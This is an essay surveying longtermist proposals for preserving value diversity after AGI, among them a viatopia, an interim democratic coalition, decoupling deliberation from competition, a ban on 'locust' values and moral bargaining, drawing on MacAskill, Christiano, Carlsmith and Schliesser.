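In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill pays too little attention to the institutions that keep a society's values diverse. MacAskill's example of an open-minded age is the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, when many philosophies competed before one became dominant. Schliesser points out that historians also call this time the Warring States period. Intellectual life flourished amid political division and violence in Renaissance Italy too, and perhaps in the India of the political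 thinker Kautilya.

Schliesser concludes that value pluralism benefits from the absence of empire. He isn't recommending war, since pluralism may have other sources, such as the division of labour, which Max Weber emphasized, or the variety of passions that people can indulge in a democracy, which Plato described. But he thinks anyone who fears rigid values should study what prevents empires and sustains diversity, whereas MacAskill treats technology as the main cause of lock-in. He adds that most of MacAskill's examples of lasting lock-in resulted from conquest, and he sees this as a reason to distrust anyone who tries to shape humanity's values permanently, especially without its consent.

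The charge of neglect is somewhat too strong, because MacAskill's limits on national populations are meant to prevent a kind of empire. But enforcing those limits requires a power stronger than the largest country, and MacAskill doesn't explain what would stop that power from becoming an empire itself.

Schliesser also finds it utopian to suppose, as the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* does, that the great powers would agree on a single institution. If he is right, a permanent lock-in by agreement is less likely, but so is a long reflection, which needs almost the same agreement.

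### A waystation and an interim government

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a more general idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He contrasts aiming for a viatopia with aiming for a fixed utopia, which later generations usually find repellent, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many arrive at once. A viatopia would have what is useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid negative-sum competition. It would keep a wide range of futures possible, help better arguments win, and be hard to overturn.

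Requiring stability brings back the lock-in paradox. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill compares his aim to the convention that wrote the United States Constitution, because his aim is to lock in a process of deliberation rather than a particular outcome. The comparison also shows how hard it is to separate process from outcome, since the Constitution's amendment procedure prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves.

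A more concrete proposal addresses the danger that whoever builds AGI first could gain a large enough lead to become a world government by default. Schliesser's doubts about world peace would then be less reassuring, since one power could impose its rule without anyone's agreement. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that this possibility makes it more desirable for a coalition of democracies to build AGI. The coalition would govern the project under an interim arrangement that expired after a set number of years, as the first agreement for the satellite organisation Intelsat did. By then, its members could use advanced AI to help design something better. MacAskill and Hadshar hold these conclusions weakly and don't claim that such a project would be best overall.

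MacAskill and Hadshar would also fix each country's voting power in advance, because AGI will make rapid population growth possible. Suppose a country with a tenth of the coalition's people began creating digital citizens, doubling its population every month. Under one person, one vote, it would have a majority in just over three months. Fixed votes would remove this incentive to multiply, which is the kind of selection pressure Bostrom fears. But after a year of such growth, each citizen's share of the country's fixed vote would be 1/4,096 of what it was at the start. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate.

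In the interview, MacAskill admits that there is a "huge tension" between this project and his wish to spread power widely. He argues that any one democracy might turn authoritarian, but that five are unlikely to do so together. If each had an independent 20% chance, the chance of all five becoming authoritarian would be about 1 in 3,000. But the chance of at least three doing so would be 6%, and three would be a majority if votes were equal. The risk would be higher if AI put all five under the same pressures. MacAskill's better argument is that each member would want the AI systems' rules to forbid helping anyone stage a coup in another member country.

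These safeguards are institutional, so they partly answer Schliesser's complaint, although MacAskill and Hadshar don't present them as a reply. They don't satisfy his wish to prevent empire, because countries outside the coalition would receive benefits and promises to respect their sovereignty, but no vote. The end date is also hard to enforce, because a coalition that could dominate the world could vote to extend its own rule. The members could build AI systems that refused to serve a government past its end date, but this would work only if the members couldn't agree to change the systems first.

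### Separating deliberation from competition

Christiano would rather let competition continue but "decouple" it from deliberation, in which people learn, argue and work out what they want. Competition rewards people for adopting whichever ideas spread best and relying on whichever AI is available first. Decoupling is meant to let people go on competing without the contest determining what they come to value.

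If two rivals have AI systems that faithfully serve them, the systems can earn money, defend their owners and fight wars while the owners take as long as they like to decide what they want. The owners' own labour would soon contribute so little that they would lose almost nothing by withdrawing it. Once they had decided, they would tell the systems how to use the resources. Christiano imagines many people living recognisably human lives throughout, changing themselves slowly and only when they are ready.

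This doesn't require a world government, but it does rely on the strategy-stealing assumption. If locusts can expand faster by burning resources, the AI systems must either do the same or fall behind, and their owners may have few resources left by the time they finish thinking.

Even faithful AI systems might not keep deliberation separate from competition. People need to talk to each other to deliberate well, but each conversation is also a chance to manipulate someone. Rivals therefore have a reason to become smarter as fast as possible, if only to avoid being fooled. They could deliberate separately for a long time, but each might then return determined to deceive the other. Christiano expects the separation to be messy and has no complete solution.

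He also worries that without competition, deliberation could lose something that keeps it sane. A community with terrible habits of reasoning usually loses influence to others, but if AI systems competed on its behalf, it could keep its fortune and spend it on something absurd. He suggests that people keep some safe kinds of competition, such as countries trying to be good places to live. People could also look for choices that would make them lose in open competition, and consider whether they still endorse those choices.

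Wei Dai thinks this problem is much larger. The habits of argument that people now rely on came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because other countries were conquered, feared conquest, or wanted the same living standards. He suspects that without such pressure, habits of reasoning will drift like fashions in clothing. He expects bad deliberation to destroy well over half of the future's potential value.

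Christiano guesses a loss of 20% of the future's value, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid. Competition might prevent half of those avoidable mistakes, so on his figures, removing competitive pressure entirely would mean losing about 5% of the future's value. Dai thinks progress may be impossible without competition.

Christiano thinks many of the avoidable losses would come from people locking in their own mistakes. For instance, someone might order their AI systems never to question a religion or ideology again. He is therefore inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, even if people want to make them. That would leave more values open to change, but somebody would have to decide which commitments to forbid and enforce the decision.

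### Banning only the locusts

If most rivals can reach agreements, perhaps people need to prohibit only those that can't. A listener at Carlsmith's talk suggested allowing any values except those of locusts. Carlsmith accepts that this narrow ban would help if locusts were the only serious exception to the strategy-stealing assumption. But people would first have to examine the other exceptions, such as agents that win because they lie or refuse to stop and think.

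A ban on locusts would be hard to confine to extreme cases, because they are unlikely to appear fully formed. If selection favours slightly more locust-like agents at every stage, as Carlsmith suspects, agents just inside any legal limit would become common. Inspectors would also have to judge motives, since an altruist saving everything for later would look much like a self-promoting entity. The same selection could happen inside companies, governments and the inspectorate itself.

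Enforcement would be easiest before anyone left the solar system. Suppose a hidden lineage of locusts starts with a billionth of the resources that everyone else has, and this ratio doubles every ten years. The locusts would take about 300 years to match everyone else's resources, so inspectors would have many chances to find them. Inspectors would have far fewer chances if the lineage had launched a probe towards another galaxy in its first year.

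Carlsmith compares the ban's enforcers to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. The ban might grow into limits on reproduction, technology or settling space. Its enforcers could become tyrants, or act like a guild that keeps out all newcomers, until learning and discovery stopped. He adds that supporters of the ban tend to imagine its best version, which may not be the one they get. Some of this control may be necessary anyway to stop people from creating minds designed to suffer, or weapons that could destroy everything. If so, banning locusts as well would require less new power than banning them alone.

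The case for a ban also depends on how much harm locusts would do. A commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and guesses that ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20% of the future's value. Someone who accepted that guess should reject even a perfectly effective ban if its enforcer had more than a 20% chance of ruining everything. The commenter still favours precautions while it is unclear whether attack or defence is stronger.

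Carlsmith tentatively thinks that, despite these dangers, the best futures require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locusts. Another listener remarked that this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, and Carlsmith agreed that his view wasn't far from that.

### Bargains between different values

Bargaining requires less agreement than a shared plan for the future. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a world where most people want a pleasant, fairly conventional utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, even if the minority started with very little.

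Such a bargain works because the majority's wishes are easy to satisfy. If the majority owned 990 of 1,000 galaxies but had no use for more than ten, it might give up the other 980 for something small, such as a few nearby stars. If both groups always wanted more galaxies, but for different purposes, the minority would have nothing worth a galaxy to offer and would keep its original 1%.

Two groups can also share resources if they create something they both value, such as minds that are both blissful and wise. Similar values may make this harder. For example, two groups that each care most about worshipping their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

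It therefore matters how much people with good values own before they start trading. As people get richer, they might spend more on helping others, since there is a limit to what they want to buy for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse are cautious about this, because some people may want endless copies of themselves or endless shrines in their honour. Billionaires today give away about $50 billion a year, which is only 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

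Bargaining could also solve the free-rider problem that Bostrom thought would doom eudaemonic life. Suppose that each dollar given to a fund for protecting such life is worth a thousandth of a cent to each of a million people. Nobody has a selfish reason to give alone, but if everyone agrees to give a dollar, each gets $10 worth of benefit. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that future people may gain a great deal from such agreements. They would be voluntarily paying for some of what Bostrom's subsidies were meant to provide.

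Threats are the most serious danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture billions of them unless an animal lover handed over her resources. Such threats could do enormous harm even if people seldom carried them out. If 1% of all resources went into carrying them out, and a unit of suffering outweighed 100 units of happiness, the future would be slightly worse than nothing. People with good values may be unwilling to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to those who do. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices, but they are not sure that a legal system able to prevent them would be stable.

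Bargaining also fails if the people with the best values aren't represented. If one person in a million holds those values, a ruling group of 100 people picked at random has only a one in 10,000 chance of including any of them, while a coalition that represents 100 million people would include about 100. Majority rule could still shut them out by banning something the majority cares little about but the minority values above everything else.

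MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. He now estimates 5–10%, largely because of the arguments about trade and convergence. But competition would still affect the outcome of bargaining, because what each side can demand depends on what it has already won. If trading continues, patient and fast-growing owners will also have more to offer in each round.

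| Proposal | What is fixed | What stays open | Who enforces it | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom's singleton | Basic laws that make eudaemonic life pay | Ways of life that don't threaten it | A single highest power | It becomes a permanent tyranny, or subsidises the wrong minds |
| Long reflection | A ban on irreversible steps, and rules for debate | Final values | A world authority or a binding agreement | The authority imposes its own values, or people never agree |
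| Interim coalition | Voting weights and an end date | The permanent form of government | Several democracies | The coalition refuses to give up power |
| Decoupling | AI systems' loyalty to their owners | Each owner's values | Mostly the owners' AI systems | Manipulation, foolish deliberation, or faster rivals |
| Ban on locusts | A list of forbidden values | All other values | Inspectors with worldwide reach | The list grows, or one lineage escapes |
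| Moral bargaining | Property rights and contracts | What each group does with its share | Courts or AI systems that both sides trust | Threats, or too few owners with good values |

Some of the proposals could be combined. A coalition that enforced contracts, punished threats and stopped locusts could leave most other questions to bargaining. It would need less control over people's lives than a coalition that had to decide which minds deserved a subsidy, but it would still need enough force to defeat any owner who refused to comply, including the richest.
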